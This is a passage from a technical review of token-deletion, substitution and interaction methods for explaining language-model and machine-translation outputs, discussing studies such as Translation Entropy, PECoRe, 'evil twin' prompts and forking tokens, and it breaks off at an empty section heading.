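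An exhaustive search is feasible if the set is small. Trying every set of up to three tokens from a 40-token prompt takes 10,700 runs. For larger sets, Vafa and colleagues start with no tokens and repeatedly add the one that raises the probability of $y$ most, until $y$ becomes the model's first choice. This search has the opposite weakness to pruning. If two tokens help only when both are present, the search may add several other tokens before it adds either of the pair. Pruning would keep both, because deleting either one would make $y$ much less likely.

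The researchers also searched exhaustively for the smallest possible sets on 40 of the capital-city and similar prompts. On those prompts, the greedy sets were on average about 1.2 times as large as the smallest ones. Over the whole test, the greedy sets averaged 7.1 tokens, compared with 14.5 for the next-best method, which added tokens in order of their average attention weight.

The results for translation are more mixed. On 500 German–English sentence pairs in which people had linked the corresponding words, the greedy search chose 4.9 source words for each English word, less than half as many as any other method. Its sets also matched the human links more closely. But the first word it chose was one of the linked words in 64 percent of cases, versus 66 percent for average attention. The greedy search was therefore no better at finding the single most important word, and its advantage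 came from the set as a whole and from stopping early.

A smallest sufficient set can cause a false negative when two tokens are redundant. The set contains only one of them, so a reader may assume that the other is irrelevant. To check for this, the researcher can delete the set from the full prompt and search again. If the remaining tokens still produce the same output, they contain another sufficient set.

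Unnatural inputs are also a problem, because a set of five words from a long passage is much stranger than a passage with one word missing. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on texts with random words removed, and report that this didn't make it worse at predicting ordinary text. Most of their results therefore describe the fine-tuned model. For the original GPT-2, a set may be larger than necessary because the model handles fragments badly.

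### Interactions in longer prompts

Later work has looked for groups of words in longer texts and larger models. Chang and colleagues search for the *k* tokens whose joint removal most lowers the probability of the original response. They start with the tokens that have the largest gradients, then repeatedly swap one chosen token for another and keep the swap if the probability falls.

On news articles, masking the top three tokens from a leave-one-out ranking left 91 percent of the probability of LLaMA-2's response, barely less than the 94 percent left by masking three random tokens. Masking the three tokens from the joint search left 60 percent. For Vicuna, another 7-billion-parameter model, the figures on the same articles were 38 percent for leave-one-out and 32 percent for the joint search. Leave-one-out therefore missed most of the influence in LLaMA-2 but little of it in Vicuna. The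 comparison favours the joint search because that method directly minimises the probability being measured. The gap was smaller when LLaMA-2 wrote new responses, whose BLEU scores against the original were 69 for the joint search, 76 for leave-one-out and 79 for random tokens.

This search finds an influential group of tokens, but it doesn't show how they combine. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) estimates the interactions themselves. One example is a film review containing "Her acting never fails to impress". "Fails" sounds negative, but "never fails" is a compliment. Methods that give each word one score mark both "never" and "fails" as positive, which hides the fact that the effect comes from their combination. A 1,000-word text has about 500,000 pairs of words and 166 million groups of three, far too many to test separately. *SPEX* instead masks many words at once, in patterns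 based on error-correcting codes. Each interaction causes a characteristic pattern of rises and falls across the runs, which a decoding algorithm uses to identify the words involved. The method relies on only a few interactions having much effect.

For a text with 100 parts, this takes about 20,000 runs. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reached the same accuracy with about a tenth as many runs in *ProxySPEX*. They masked random sets of words, trained a group of decision trees to predict the model's output, and read the interactions from the trees. This worked because interactions among many words usually came with interactions among fewer of those words. In 20 examples from film reviews and image captions, the list of strongest interactions included, on average, more than 80 percent of the smaller groups formed by removing one member from a listed interaction.

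Random masking also reveals tokens that a leave-one-out sweep misses. In the redundant pair, the average score over all four combinations is 4 when A is present and 2 when A is absent. These averages differ because half the combinations leave out B. The difference is also 2 for the joint pair, so the averages for single tokens don't distinguish the pairs, but the trees can also learn the interaction.

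Butler and colleagues predicted the model's output about 15 to 25 percent more accurately than methods that give each part of the input one score. The test used new masks on the same texts, so it doesn't show that an interaction would recur in other texts. The masks also removed about half the words on average, and words that interact in a half-masked text may not interact when the prompt is nearly complete. For question answering over several articles, the input was divided into whole sentences rather than tokens. A researcher could use the method to find candidate pairs, then delete only those pairs from the full prompt and repeat the test on new prompts.

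Baniecki and colleagues studied pairs of tokens in Gemma 3, using a method that scores each input token by tracing the output back through the network. They measured how masking one token changed the other's score. In a prompt about a chest scan, masking "embolism" lowered the score of "pulmonary", but masking "pulmonary" raised the score of "embolism". The ordinary interaction term can't show this difference in direction because it gives each pair a single value. However, these are changes in attribution scores, not in the output, and the researchers describe their language-model results as a showcase of a few prompts.

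Researchers are also developing faster ways to calculate ordinary leave-one-out effects. Liaw and colleagues have an algorithm that, if the model meets a stability condition, needs a number of runs that depends on the required accuracy but not on prompt length. This would greatly reduce the compute needed to sweep long prompts. But the algorithm estimates the same quantity, so two redundant tokens would still each score zero.

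### A checklist for published claims

The questions that matter depend on the claim. For example, a claim about how a model treats a word needs to be tested on new prompts, but a claim about one prompt doesn't.

- What exactly did the researchers edit, and which output measure did they use?
- How many edits, positions and measures did they try before choosing the ones they report?
- How large is the effect compared with the same edit on similar tokens that shouldn't matter?
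- Does the effect remain with a substitute of the same length, and is it larger than the effect of random substitutes?
- If the model sampled its outputs, how much did repeated runs of the unedited prompt differ?
- Did the tested words appear equally often in each position, and was each answer correct equally often?
- Does the reported size of the effect come from prompts that played no part in choosing the token, including some with different wording?
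- If the claim is that a token doesn't matter, did the researchers also delete it together with words that could supply the same information?
- If the claim is that a few tokens are enough, did they try another search order and look for a second set in the remaining text?
- Did they run these tests on the original model, or on one they had retrained to handle missing words?

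## Source-token sweeps in translation

A vocabulary sweep of the translation model MarianMT shows how much the choice of measure and controls can matter. In *Translation Entropy*, Gross, Harel and Kanter (2025) used this encoder-decoder model, which has about 75 million parameters, to translate English sentences into French. They chose 100 English tokens and 30 sentences containing each one. In each sentence, they replaced the chosen token with each of the roughly 30,000 others in the vocabulary and counted the substitutes that left the French translation identical. This required about 90 million translations for one language direction.

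The smaller a token's equivalent set in a sentence, the more the translation depends on that token. The sentences came from MarianMT's training data, which could have distorted the results. To check this, the researchers trained a copy of the model on 200,000 of the million sentence pairs and got the same entropy values for sentences inside and outside that subset.

### From counts to entropy

For each token, Gross and colleagues kept the 24 sentences with the smallest equivalent sets. If substitute $i$ preserves the translation in $c_i$ of those sentences, then

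$$P_i = \frac{c_i}{24}, \qquad S(T) = -\sum_i P_i \log_2 P_i$$

They call $S(T)$ the entropy of token $T$, and its average over the chosen tokens is the translator's translation entropy. They assume that a lower value means a better translator. The contribution of one substitute depends on how often it works:

| Sentences in which the substitute works | $P_i$ | Contribution in bits |
|---|---|---|
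| 1 of 24 | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| 6 of 24 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 9 of 24 | 0.375 | 0.53 |
| 18 of 24 | 0.75 | 0.31 |
| 24 of 24 | 1 | 0 |

Gross and colleagues regard a substitute that always works as a true synonym, so it adds nothing. They treat one that rarely works as noise. Thousands of such tokens at 0.19 bits each would outweigh everything else, so for their main results they count only substitutes that work in more than five of the 24 sentences. This threshold partly replaces a test on fresh prompts, since it removes substitutes that succeed by accident in one sentence.

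For "Nice", substitutes such as "nice" and "lovey" often worked, while "jug", "broad" and "ese" worked only occasionally. The entropy was about 2 bits for "Nice" and about 14 for "buy". Each substitute can add at most 0.53 bits, so "buy" must have had at least 26 substitutes above the threshold, while four would be enough for "Nice".

Although the formula looks like ordinary entropy, it is closer to a weighted count of imperfect substitutes. Ordinary entropy measures uncertainty over options whose probabilities add up to one. Here, each $P_i$ is the probability that one substitute belongs to the equivalent set, so the $P_i$ add up to the average size of that set. Ordinary entropy over 30,000 tokens can't exceed 15 bits, but this quantity can reach thousands.

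### Comparing directions and translators

A few tokens had very high entropies, so Gross and colleagues also averaged over the 95 tokens with the lowest entropies. They tested two other translators, Facebook's NLLB-200 and a version of Google's T5-Base further trained on 200,000 sentence pairs. The table gives the results with the threshold.

| Translator | Direction | All 100 tokens | Lowest 95 |
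|---|---|---|---|
| MarianMT | English to French | 29.5 | 3.6 |
| MarianMT | French to English | 20.7 | 9.5 |
| NLLB-200 | English to French | 73.5 | 13.0 |
| NLLB-200 | French to English | 251.2 | 108.9 |
| T5-Base | English to French | 90.9 | 2.8 |
| T5-Base | French to English | 394.0 | 295.9 |
| MarianMT | English to Hebrew | 8.0 | 5.7 |
| MarianMT | Hebrew to English | 17.5 | 6.3 |

Gross and colleagues conclude from the last column that MarianMT's entropy is about 2.5 times as high from French to English as from English to French. With all 100 tokens, it is higher from English to French. Five tokens account for 88 percent of the English-to-French total, so the comparison depends heavily on whether those five are included.

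Other evidence also supports a difference between the directions. Without the threshold, MarianMT still has a higher value for French to English on all 100 tokens (553 bits against 387), and the other two translators also have higher values in that direction. The cause is less clear. Gross and colleagues think the difference probably comes from the languages, because English and Hebrew gave similar values both ways. But that similarity also depends on dropping five tokens. With all 100, the value for Hebrew to English is more than twice the value for English to Hebrew.

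Grammar could explain part of the difference. French has "petit", "petite", "petits" and "petites" where English has only "small", so several French tokens can correctly lead to the same English sentence. But it alone can't explain why the ratio between the directions is about 2.6 for MarianMT and over 100 for T5-Base. T5-Base was poor at translating from French, with a BLEU score of 5.6 before the extra training and 28.2 after it, compared with 39.8 for MarianMT.

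The measure is also unreliable for ranking translators. On the lowest 95 tokens, T5-Base comes first for English to French, although BLEU and COMET both favour MarianMT and COMET puts T5-Base last. Without the threshold, MarianMT comes first. Gross and colleagues report that the ranking stays the same if the threshold rises from five sentences to nine, but in their French-to-English figures T5-Base is last at five and NLLB-200 is last at nine. The entropy doesn't adjust for vocabulary size either. A model for many languages, such as NLLB-200, needs a larger vocabulary, which gives the sweep more chances to find a substitute.

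The measure did track quality when the researchers kept only the first few blocks of MarianMT's decoder, trained a new output layer on top, and repeated the sweep without the threshold. The average over the lowest 95 tokens fell from 10,712 bits with one block to 908 with four and 116 with all six. At 0.53 bits per substitute, 10,712 bits means at least 20,000 working substitutes per token on average, so most of the vocabulary could replace the word in at least one sentence without changing the output. The full decoder's translations depended far more on individual source words.

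### Words that the translator leaves out

One sentence in the sweep was "(gunshots, dog groaning) weren't you supposed to be getting some wine?" MarianMT translated it as "Tu n'étais pas censé prendre du vin ?", which omits the bracketed text. About 29,000 tokens could replace "dog" without changing the French. The bracketed text looks like a sound description from a film subtitle, and the model may have learned from subtitles to omit such descriptions.

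Gross and colleagues call such cases meaningless and use only the 24 smallest of each token's 30 equivalent sets, partly to remove them. That makes sense for comparing how translators handle the words they do translate, but the discarded sentences are the clearest evidence of which tokens don't drive a translation. If the translator left a word out in 11 of its 30 sentences, dropping the six largest sets would leave five of those sentences, and a substitute that worked only in those five would fall just short of the threshold. The word's entropy could then look normal even though the translator had ignored the word in more than a third of the sentences.

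Low entropy does not prove sensitivity to the source either. A translator that produced the same French sentence for every input would have $P_i = 1$ for every substitute, so its entropy would be zero, the best possible score. Gross and colleagues note that entropy can be zero with any number of substitutes that always work, and recommend also reporting the size of the equivalent set, which would reveal that this translator's output does not depend on the source.

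An identical output can also be wrong. If "jug" replaces "Nice" and the French stays the same, the translation no longer matches the English, but the sweep counts this the same way as a substitution of "nice", where keeping the translation is correct. Exact match also counts a good synonym as a failure if the French changes to an equally good sentence. Recording the log-probability of the original translation for each substitute would distinguish small shifts in wording from large losses, and a person could check whether the most frequent substitutes have the same meaning.

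### Replacing two words at once

Gross and colleagues also tried replacing two words in the same sentence. They found the equivalent set of each word separately, then tested every combination of one substitute from each set. For tokens $A$ and $B$ with equivalent sets $E_A$ and $E_B$, and with $E_{AB}$ for the combinations that preserved the translation, they report

$$|E_{AB}| > 0.5\,|E_A|\,|E_B|$$

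They ran this on about 100 sentences and published details for 13. Single words in those examples had between 2 and 245 equivalents, less than 1 percent of the vocabulary. Between 51 and 94 percent of the combinations preserved the translation, with a median of 78 percent. In "One kid tried to play another kid", for instance, "kid" had 2 equivalents and "play" had 53, and 97 of the 106 combinations preserved the French translation.

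Two substitutions that are harmless separately are usually harmless together, but not always. The exceptions can occur even when the words are unrelated, though Gross and colleagues attribute them to a connection in meaning, which may be true of some sentences. Suppose the original translation leads its nearest rival by 1 nat, and each substitution reduces the lead by 0.6. Either substitution alone leaves the translation ahead by 0.4 nats, but the two together put it behind by 0.2. Comparing log-probabilities would show that neither substitution changed the other's effect.

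The published share may also be too high. A remark in the paper implies that each set includes the original token. If so, some combinations change at most one word and are certain to work. Excluding them lowers the figure for "One kid tried to play another kid" from 92 to 83 percent, and the lowest of the 13 figures from 51 to 48 percent, which is below the reported limit of 50 percent.

The test can't find substitutions that work only as a pair, because it tries only tokens that work alone. "Thank you" and "many thanks" can both become "merci", but "many you" and "thank thanks" probably wouldn't. There could be more equivalent pairs than the sweep finds.

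### Erasing source words to find alignments

Word alignment means matching each word in a translation to the source word that it translates. In the years before *Translation Entropy*, researchers often read alignments from attention weights. Li, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On the Word Alignment from Neural Machine Translation*, compared this with erasing source words one at a time. For target word $y_i$ and source word $x_j$, they computed

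$$R(y_i, x_j) = P(y_i \mid y_{<i}, x) - P(y_i \mid y_{<i}, x_{(j,0)})$$

where $x_{(j,0)}$ is the source sentence with a zero vector in place of the embedding of $x_j$, and $y_{<i}$ is the translation before $y_i$. They matched each target word to the source word with the largest $R$. This is a leave-one-out sweep with plain probability as the measure.

They tested the method on six-layer transformers that translated Chinese and German into English, using sentences that experts had aligned by hand. The table gives alignment error rates in percent, so lower is better.

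| Method | Chinese to English | German to English |
|---|---|---|
| Co-occurrence in the training data, without the translator | 65.7 | 53.0 |
| Attention, best layer | 45.2 | 54.0 |
| Erasing source words | 41.8 | 42.8 |
| Aligner trained on the translator's internal vectors | 38.9 | 39.3 |
| FAST ALIGN, a statistical aligner | 36.6 | 26.6 |

In German, even the best attention layer did slightly worse than counting which words tend to occur together. Erasure did better than attention in both languages but worse than FAST ALIGN, which was built for alignment.

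Li and colleagues first tested the methods on human reference translations, which the model might never have written. The ranking changed when they hand-aligned the model's own translations of 200 Chinese sentences. Erasure did best, with an error rate of 20.4 percent, compared with 25.2 percent for FAST ALIGN and 29.8 percent for the trained aligner. These rates are not directly comparable with those in the table because the target sentences differ.

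The researchers also tried replacing each source word with words drawn at random according to their frequency, instead of a zero vector, and averaging the results. On Chinese, the error rate was 44.9 percent with one random word, 41.8 with 20 and 41.7 with 50. A zero vector gave 41.8 percent in a single run. Li and colleagues suggest that zeros worked well because the translation model was trained with dropout, which randomly sets parts of vectors to zero. A model trained without dropout might react more strangely to a zero vector.

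A sweep can correctly identify the most influential source token and still be marked as making an alignment error. In "The bank was steep", a human annotator would align the French "rive" with "bank", even though a translator chooses "rive" over "banque" because of "steep". If erasing "steep" had the largest effect, the test would count this as a mistake. A low error rate shows that a sweep can recover translation pairs, but the test penalises it for picking out the context words that often make single-token effects interesting.

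Li and colleagues found another reason for disagreement. They erased source words and earlier words of the translation one at a time, and compared the largest drop in a target word's probability from each side. For about 30 percent of target words, an earlier word of the translation caused the larger drop. In translation from Chinese, the alignment error rate was 63.3 percent for these words and 33.0 percent for the rest. For example, no Chinese word corresponds to "a" in "Zheng he is a world famous navigator". A sweep of the source alone matched "a" to the Chinese for "navigator", but the English word "is" influenced it more.

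They also report that the model made more mistakes on wrongly aligned words. For the German source, the reference word was not the model's first choice in 35.6 percent of those cases, compared with 23.6 percent when the alignment was right. They interpret this to mean that bad alignment leads to bad translation. But unusual words could cause both problems, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

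In *LATIM*, Pitorro and Treviso (2025) extended work on alignment beyond the transformer to Mamba, which carries information forward in a running state instead of using attention. They split each output vector into contributions from the earlier tokens. In an example from a 370-million-parameter Mamba translating German, these contributions matched the correct alignment more closely than earlier methods did. But the contributions come from decomposing a single run, so a large one doesn't show how the output would change without that word. Liu and colleagues tested general-purpose language models on German–English translation, but they blanked groups of tokens rather than single source words.

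### False translations set off by one added word

Adding a word to the source sentence can damage a translation far more than removing one. In *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues (2018) used a simple search that added a token to the source sentence and looked for a drastically different translation. They found that this could make translation models write text unconnected to the source, which they called hallucinations.

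*The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (2021) used a version of this search to test whether memorised sentences are especially vulnerable. The researchers trained German–English transformers with 42 million parameters on different random subsets of the same data. They considered a sentence memorised if models translated it much better when it had been in their training set. Then they took the 100 most memorised sentences and 100 random others, and tried 30 common words at the start of each, one at a time.

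When the researchers measured memorisation with chrF, 51 of the memorised sentences produced at least one hallucination, compared with one of the random sentences. Over all 3,000 insertions in each group, the memorised sentences produced 431 hallucinations and the random sentences produced one. The difference was smaller with BLEU, where 42 memorised and 2 random sentences produced at least one hallucination. It was smallest with exact matches to the reference translation, a much cruder measure, where the counts were 8 and 4.

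For each of the 51 vulnerable sentences, the model hallucinated with about eight of the 30 added words on average. The particular word often didn't matter much, so reporting the hallucinations as effects of the added words would be misleading. The insertion probably disrupted a memorised sequence, and it also moved every source word one place along. Researchers who tested only one added word could easily attribute the change to that word's meaning.

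These models are tiny by current standards, and each was trained on only part of a collection of about 160,000 sentence pairs, so the rates can't be applied to today's large language models. Researchers can still use the same design on those larger models. Memorised passages are a sensible place to start, since a model may continue them from memory without depending on each input word.

### The source and the translation so far

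A translator reads the words it has already written as well as the source. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, measured how much each side contributes. They used layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the logit of the most probable next token and works backwards through the network. At each step it divides a unit's score among the units that fed into it, so the total stays the same. When the scores reach the input, the shares for each target position $t$ satisfy

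$$R_t(\text{source}) + R_t(\text{target}) = 1$$

At the first position the source has the whole share, because no translation exists yet.

Averaged over 1,000 English–French pairs of equal length, the source's share fell as the translation grew, and dropped sharply at the final token, which ends the sentence. By then, the translation itself gives much of the information about whether it is complete. The source's share was larger in models trained on more data, across a range of one million to 30 million sentence pairs.

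These shares don't measure token effects. A source word can have a large share even if deleting it changes nothing because another word takes over its role. The shares also include only positive contributions, so they don't identify words that made the prediction less likely. Still, the falling share suggests that fixed-output scoring is more likely to hide a source word's effect late in the sentence, where more of the original translation stays in place.

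Voita and colleagues tested the effect of the translation so far more directly by replacing it with the beginning of an unrelated sentence. Even one unrelated token sharply reduced the source's share of influence at later positions. An early error can therefore weaken the influence of the whole source sentence, which may help explain how one edit can lead to a hallucination.

They suspected that training contributes to this problem, because a translator normally learns from correct translations and so rarely has to continue from its own mistakes. When they trained a model by scoring its own complete translations, the source kept a larger share after unrelated beginnings than in any other model they compared. Randomly replacing 10 percent of the target words during ordinary training had a similar but smaller effect.

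Among the source tokens, the marker that ends the source sentence had the most influence, followed by the final punctuation mark and the last content word. Voita and colleagues suggest that the model may use the marker to estimate how much of the sentence remains. *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* (2022), which traced contributions with a different method, ALTI+, proposes instead that the model can direct attention to the marker when it doesn't need information from the source. If so, a large score for the marker would indicate that the source words have little influence. Deleting the marker wouldn't show which explanation is right, because the model was trained on few if any sentences without one.

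The ALTI+ researchers also found no source contribution when a model hallucinated, and little when it translated from English into a language with scarce training data. A source-token sweep of such outputs should find few influential words. That prediction applies to the hallucinated text itself, but the word that triggered the hallucination can still have a very large effect, because removing it may restore a normal translation.

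### When the deciding word is in an earlier sentence

Sweeping the current sentence doesn't always reveal the word that determines a translation choice. English "they" can be "ils" or "elles" in French, depending on whether the noun it refers to is masculine or feminine, and that noun often appears in an earlier sentence. *Quantifying the Plausibility of Context Reliance in Neural Machine Translation* (Sarti, Chrupała and colleagues, 2023) introduces PECoRe, a method that finds the translated words that depend on context, then traces each one to words in that context.

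In their example, the translator receives earlier sentences along with the current one and writes "Sont-elles à l'hôtel?", meaning "Are they at the hotel?" with a feminine "they". Without the earlier sentences, it would write "Ils sont à l'hôtel?" The two translations put their words in a different order, so comparing them position by position would mix up grammar and gender. PECoRe instead keeps the translation written with context and scores each of its words again without the context. One possible score is the fall in probability:

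$$d_i = P(w_i \mid w_{<i}, x, C) - P(w_i \mid w_{<i}, x)$$

Here $w_i$ is the $i$-th word of the translation, $w_{<i}$ the words before it, $x$ the current source sentence and $C$ the context. If "elles" has a high score, the method marks it as dependent on context.

For the second step, the researchers remove the context but keep the beginning "Sont-", and the translator now predicts "ils". This makes "ils" the natural alternative for a contrastive explanation like those of Yin and Neubig. An attribution method, often based on gradients, then scores each context word by its influence on the choice of "elles" over "ils". The output is a list of pairs, each linking a translated word to a context word. The context can include earlier sentences and their translations. The translations matter because a French noun may reveal a gender that its English equivalent doesn't.

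Sarti and colleagues compared such pairs with human annotations in 650 English–French examples, 250 of them from film and television dialogue. They first had to train the translation models to use context. A small model produced the annotated context-dependent words in 14 percent of the dialogue examples before this training and in 81 percent after it. On another set, which tested word choice, the figure rose only from 29 to 36 percent.

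In the first step, the researcher removes the context and measures the change, while the second step usually estimates the influence of individual words. Agreement with human annotators shows only that the estimate is plausible. The researcher can test it by deleting the chosen context word and recording the logit difference between "elles" and "ils". The researcher should also delete the source noun and its French translation together, since either may be enough to indicate the gender.

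A sweep of long documents would take less compute if researchers knew which kinds of word to focus on. In *Which Tokens Need Context?*, Appicharla, Gain and colleagues (2026) looked for them in human translations between German and English and from English into Hindi. They put another sentence before each source sentence, ran an automatic aligner on the combined text, and counted how many target words it linked to each source word. When the added sentence was the previous one in the document, pronouns lost between 11.5 and 13.4 percent of their links, while proper nouns lost at most 2 percent.

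Much of the loss for pronouns occurred even without relevant context, however. When the added sentence was drawn at random from the whole collection, pronouns still lost 8.5 percent from German to English and 7.4 percent from English to German. From English to Hindi, they lost 11.5 percent with either relevant or random sentences. The aligner may have caused this loss by linking target words to similar words in the extra sentence. Subtracting the loss caused by random sentences leaves about 5 percentage points for the German–English directions and none for Hindi.

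The study describes how an aligner links words in human translations, so it can't show what a translation model depends on. It does give a reason to start with pronouns, and PECoRe or a deletion sweep can then test them on a model's own output. Appicharla and colleagues note that in 2024 Mohammed and Niculae studied which context words influence pronoun translation, by changing the context and attributing the output to it, and that they extended the work to large language models in 2025. The prompts for those models also contain tokens that name the target language, and editing one of them can change every word of the translation.

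## Prompt-token sweeps in continuation

Prompts written by people contain a lot of redundancy, which makes it hard to tell which tokens a model depends on. *Evil twins are not that evil* (Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues, 2024, revised 2025) compares natural prompts with unintelligible ones that produce the same continuation. Pythia-6.9B, an open decoder-only model, continued Wikipedia passages averaging 39 tokens. For each passage, an automated search had found a ten-token prompt that made the model write exactly the same words.

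In one case, the natural prompt names a film critic and ends with "wrote" and an opening quotation mark. The unintelligible prompt includes the word "critics" and also ends with an opening quotation mark. After either prompt, the model generates text describing the film as a mess worth seeing.

The main experiment used 208 such cases, with continuations averaging about eight tokens. The model always generated the most probable next token. Rakotonirina and colleagues excluded passages where the model's continuation resembled the real next words, because the model might have been reproducing memorized text.

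### Deleting and replacing tokens

They began with greedy pruning, deleting tokens one at a time as long as the continuation stayed exactly the same. This shortened 73.2 percent of the unintelligible prompts by an average of 2.6 tokens, so about 19 percent of the tokens across all these prompts were unnecessary. Every prompt had to contain ten tokens, and some were probably only filler. Digits, punctuation, code fragments and the like made up 46.6 percent of the deleted tokens but only 24.1 percent of those that remained.

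They then replaced each remaining token with each of the 10,000 most frequent tokens in the Pile, the text collection behind Pythia's training. This took about 17 million continuations. For 76.4 percent of the tokens, at least one substitute left the continuation unchanged. The sets of equivalent tokens had a mean size of 302.8 and a median of 15.

The mean is much larger than the median because a minority of tokens had huge equivalent sets. Nearly a quarter had no equivalent, and half had 15 or fewer. For the mean to reach 302.8, the other half must have averaged at least 590. If 3 percent of tokens could be replaced by any of the 10,000 substitutes and the rest by none, the mean would be 300 and the median zero. The median therefore describes a typical token better, because the mean mostly reflects how many tokens have huge equivalent sets.

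### Four roles

Rakotonirina and colleagues distinguish four kinds of token by what happens when they edit them:

| Role | Effect of deletion | Effect of substitution |
|---|---|---|
| Prunable token | None | Not tested, because this sweep used the shortened prompts |
| Filler | Changes the continuation | Many unrelated tokens preserve the continuation |
| Key token | Changes the continuation | Only a few tokens preserve it, often with related meanings |
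| Last token | Almost always changes the continuation | Almost no other token preserves it |

Key tokens tended to have substitutes with related meanings, such as "Irish" for "Ireland" and "Iran" for "Tehran", though some matches were looser, such as "then" for "before". The substitutes for fillers often had nothing in common, and many were numbers, word fragments or pieces of names. Rakotonirina and colleagues suggest that a number may work wherever the continuation needs a quantity or date but not a specific one.

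A filler can be almost any token, but deleting it does harm. This may be because the model needs something to separate the neighbouring tokens, or because deletion shifts the positions of other tokens. The two sweeps can't distinguish between these explanations.

"Filler" is also a relative term. The examples in the paper use 50 equivalents as the dividing line, but even for a token with 51 equivalents, 99.5 percent of the substitutes fail. A token's role is specific to the prompt, so a filler in one prompt could be a key token in another.

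Some substitutions changed the continuation in an understandable way. For example, replacing "Phoenix" with "Toronto" changed "the largest city in Arizona" to "the largest city in Canada". The researchers' BLEU scores can distinguish such partial changes from a complete change of subject.

The four researchers then read each unintelligible prompt with its continuation and marked the tokens that looked important. Those tokens had a median of 2 equivalents, while the others had a median of 35 in the full results (the main text gives 15). So the prompts aren't completely opaque to someone who already knows the output, though identifying important tokens this way is much easier than predicting the output from the prompt.

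### The same sweeps on natural prompts

Pruning removed far more tokens from natural prompts. It shortened more than 99.5 percent of them, by an average of 23.8 tokens, or 61 percent. Some deletions were near the end, with 95 percent of the prompts losing at least one of their last ten tokens. Pruning often removed function words, punctuation and modifiers, and the remaining text sometimes read like a telegram. In the substitution sweep, the shortened natural prompts also contained both fillers and key tokens.

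Pruning removes one of two redundant words, and an exact-match test misses falls in probability, so these results don't mean that 61 percent of the words in ordinary text have no influence. Each continuation was also one that ten tokens could produce, so it may have depended on less of its original prompt than most continuations do.

The researchers repeated the sweeps on five other models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. The share of unintelligible prompts that pruning could shorten ranged from 27 percent for an instruction-tuned version of OLMo-7B to 86 percent for Pythia-12B. The results for natural prompts were much more consistent. Pruning removed an average of 54 to 63 percent of their tokens, depending on the model.

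### Does the model just follow the last token?

The last token was the hardest to delete or replace in both kinds of prompt. This is partly because a decoder-only model computes the first token of the continuation from the residual stream at the last position, which starts as the last token's embedding.

The last token also limits which words can follow. Most pairs of neighbouring tokens in the unintelligible prompts never occur in the Pile, but the pairs formed by a prompt's last token and its continuation's first token are about as common as pairs in natural text. For example, one prompt ended with "they" and its continuation began with "attack".

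A bigram model predicts each token using only the one before it. *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) describes subnetworks inside trained transformers that do the same. A transformer could therefore use the last token in much the same way, though finding such a subnetwork doesn't show how much the whole model relies on it.

The last token can't be the whole explanation. If the model used nothing else, pruning could have reduced every prompt to one token, but it left about eight tokens in the unintelligible prompts and 15 in the natural ones. Shuffling the tokens also destroyed most continuations even when the last token stayed in place. On a BLEU scale from 0 to 1, the unintelligible prompts scored 0.03 with all their tokens shuffled and 0.06 with the last one fixed. For natural prompts, the scores were 0.02 and 0.03. The order of the earlier tokens therefore matters, as does their content. (In the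 repeated-name task, likewise, the model has to choose between names that appear earlier in the prompt.)

The exact-match test may also exaggerate the last token's importance. If a researcher deletes the final "they", the model may write "they attack" instead of "attack". The complete text is then the same as before, but the continuation no longer matches, so the test counts "they" as essential.

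Fixed-output scoring could show how much of the last token's influence is limited to which word fits next. If replacing "they" makes "attack" much less likely but barely affects the words after it, the last token mainly determines the next word. If the later words also become less likely with "attack" kept in place, "they" influences them too.

Other experiments show that models rely heavily on nearby text, though not necessarily on a single token. In *Short-Context Dominance*, Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025) took passages of up to 7,000 tokens and showed three models only the last 32. They then widened the window until the model confidently predicted the correct next token. In 75 to 80 percent of cases, the last 96 tokens or fewer were enough.

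They never tried a window shorter than 32 tokens, so the result is not evidence about the effect of the last token on its own. They also used only cases where the model, given the full text, predicted the correct token by a clear margin over the next most likely one. Such tokens are probably easier than average to predict from nearby words. When Vakilian and colleagues instead required the short window to produce nearly the same next-token distribution as the full text, the models often needed more context.

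### When the model's own words change the outcome

Each token the model writes becomes part of its input, so a researcher can also sweep over the continuation to test how the rest of the text would have differed if the model had written another word at some point.

In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) call a token a "forking token" if replacing it with another likely token leads to a very different outcome. They had GPT-3.5 answer a question, always taking the most probable token. At each position in the answer, they took up to ten tokens with a probability of at least 5 percent, sampled 30 continuations from each, and used another model to extract the final answers.

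Let $o_{t,w}$ be the distribution of final answers when the model writes token $w$ at position $t$, and let $x_{<t}$ be the question and the answer before that position. The overall distribution of final answers at position $t$ is

$$o_t = \sum_w P(w \mid x_{<t})\, o_{t,w}$$

If $o_t$ stays almost constant from one position to the next, the words written there make little difference to the final answer. The researchers used a statistical model to find change points, where the distribution shifts abruptly. They tested 30 items in most tasks, with the following results:

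| Task | Share of items with at least one change point |
|---|---|
| CoinFlip (yes-or-no questions about coin flips) | 0% |
| StoryCloze (writing a story with one of two endings) | 7% |
| GSM8k (mathematical word problems) | 27% |
| AQuA (multiple-choice mathematics) | 30% |
| HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts) | 32% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) | 43% |
| LastLetter (joining the last letters of four names) | 63% |

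With about 30 items, each one accounts for roughly 3 percentage points, so small differences between tasks don't mean much. In most of these tasks, though, a substantial minority of answers had a point where the likely outcome changed suddenly.

Some of these points are easy to understand. In one HotpotQA question, the most likely final answer was Robin Tunney, which was correct, until the model had to name an actress with a certain date of birth. It wrote "Mia", for Mia Sara, and almost every continuation after that gave Mia Sara as the final answer. Others are more surprising. In a mathematics problem whose correct answer was $21, the most likely final answer was $3,528 if the model wrote an opening bracket at one point, and $504 if it wrote "by" instead.

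Bigelow and colleagues also estimated how likely a sampled answer was to reach its end without the model choosing any token that would greatly change the outcome. If $h(t)$ is the total probability of such tokens at position $t$, the chance of avoiding them all is

$$S(T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \big(1 - h(t)\big)$$

The paper's printed formula is different, but its values would rise along the text, whereas the survival rates it reports fall. Small risks add up over a long text. With a risk of 1.5 percent at each of 100 positions, the chance of avoiding every such token is 22 percent. The averages for the seven tasks ranged from 13 to 33 percent. Those figures used a strict threshold, which with two possible answers would require each answer's probability to change by more than 0.42.

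### Separating forks from sampling noise

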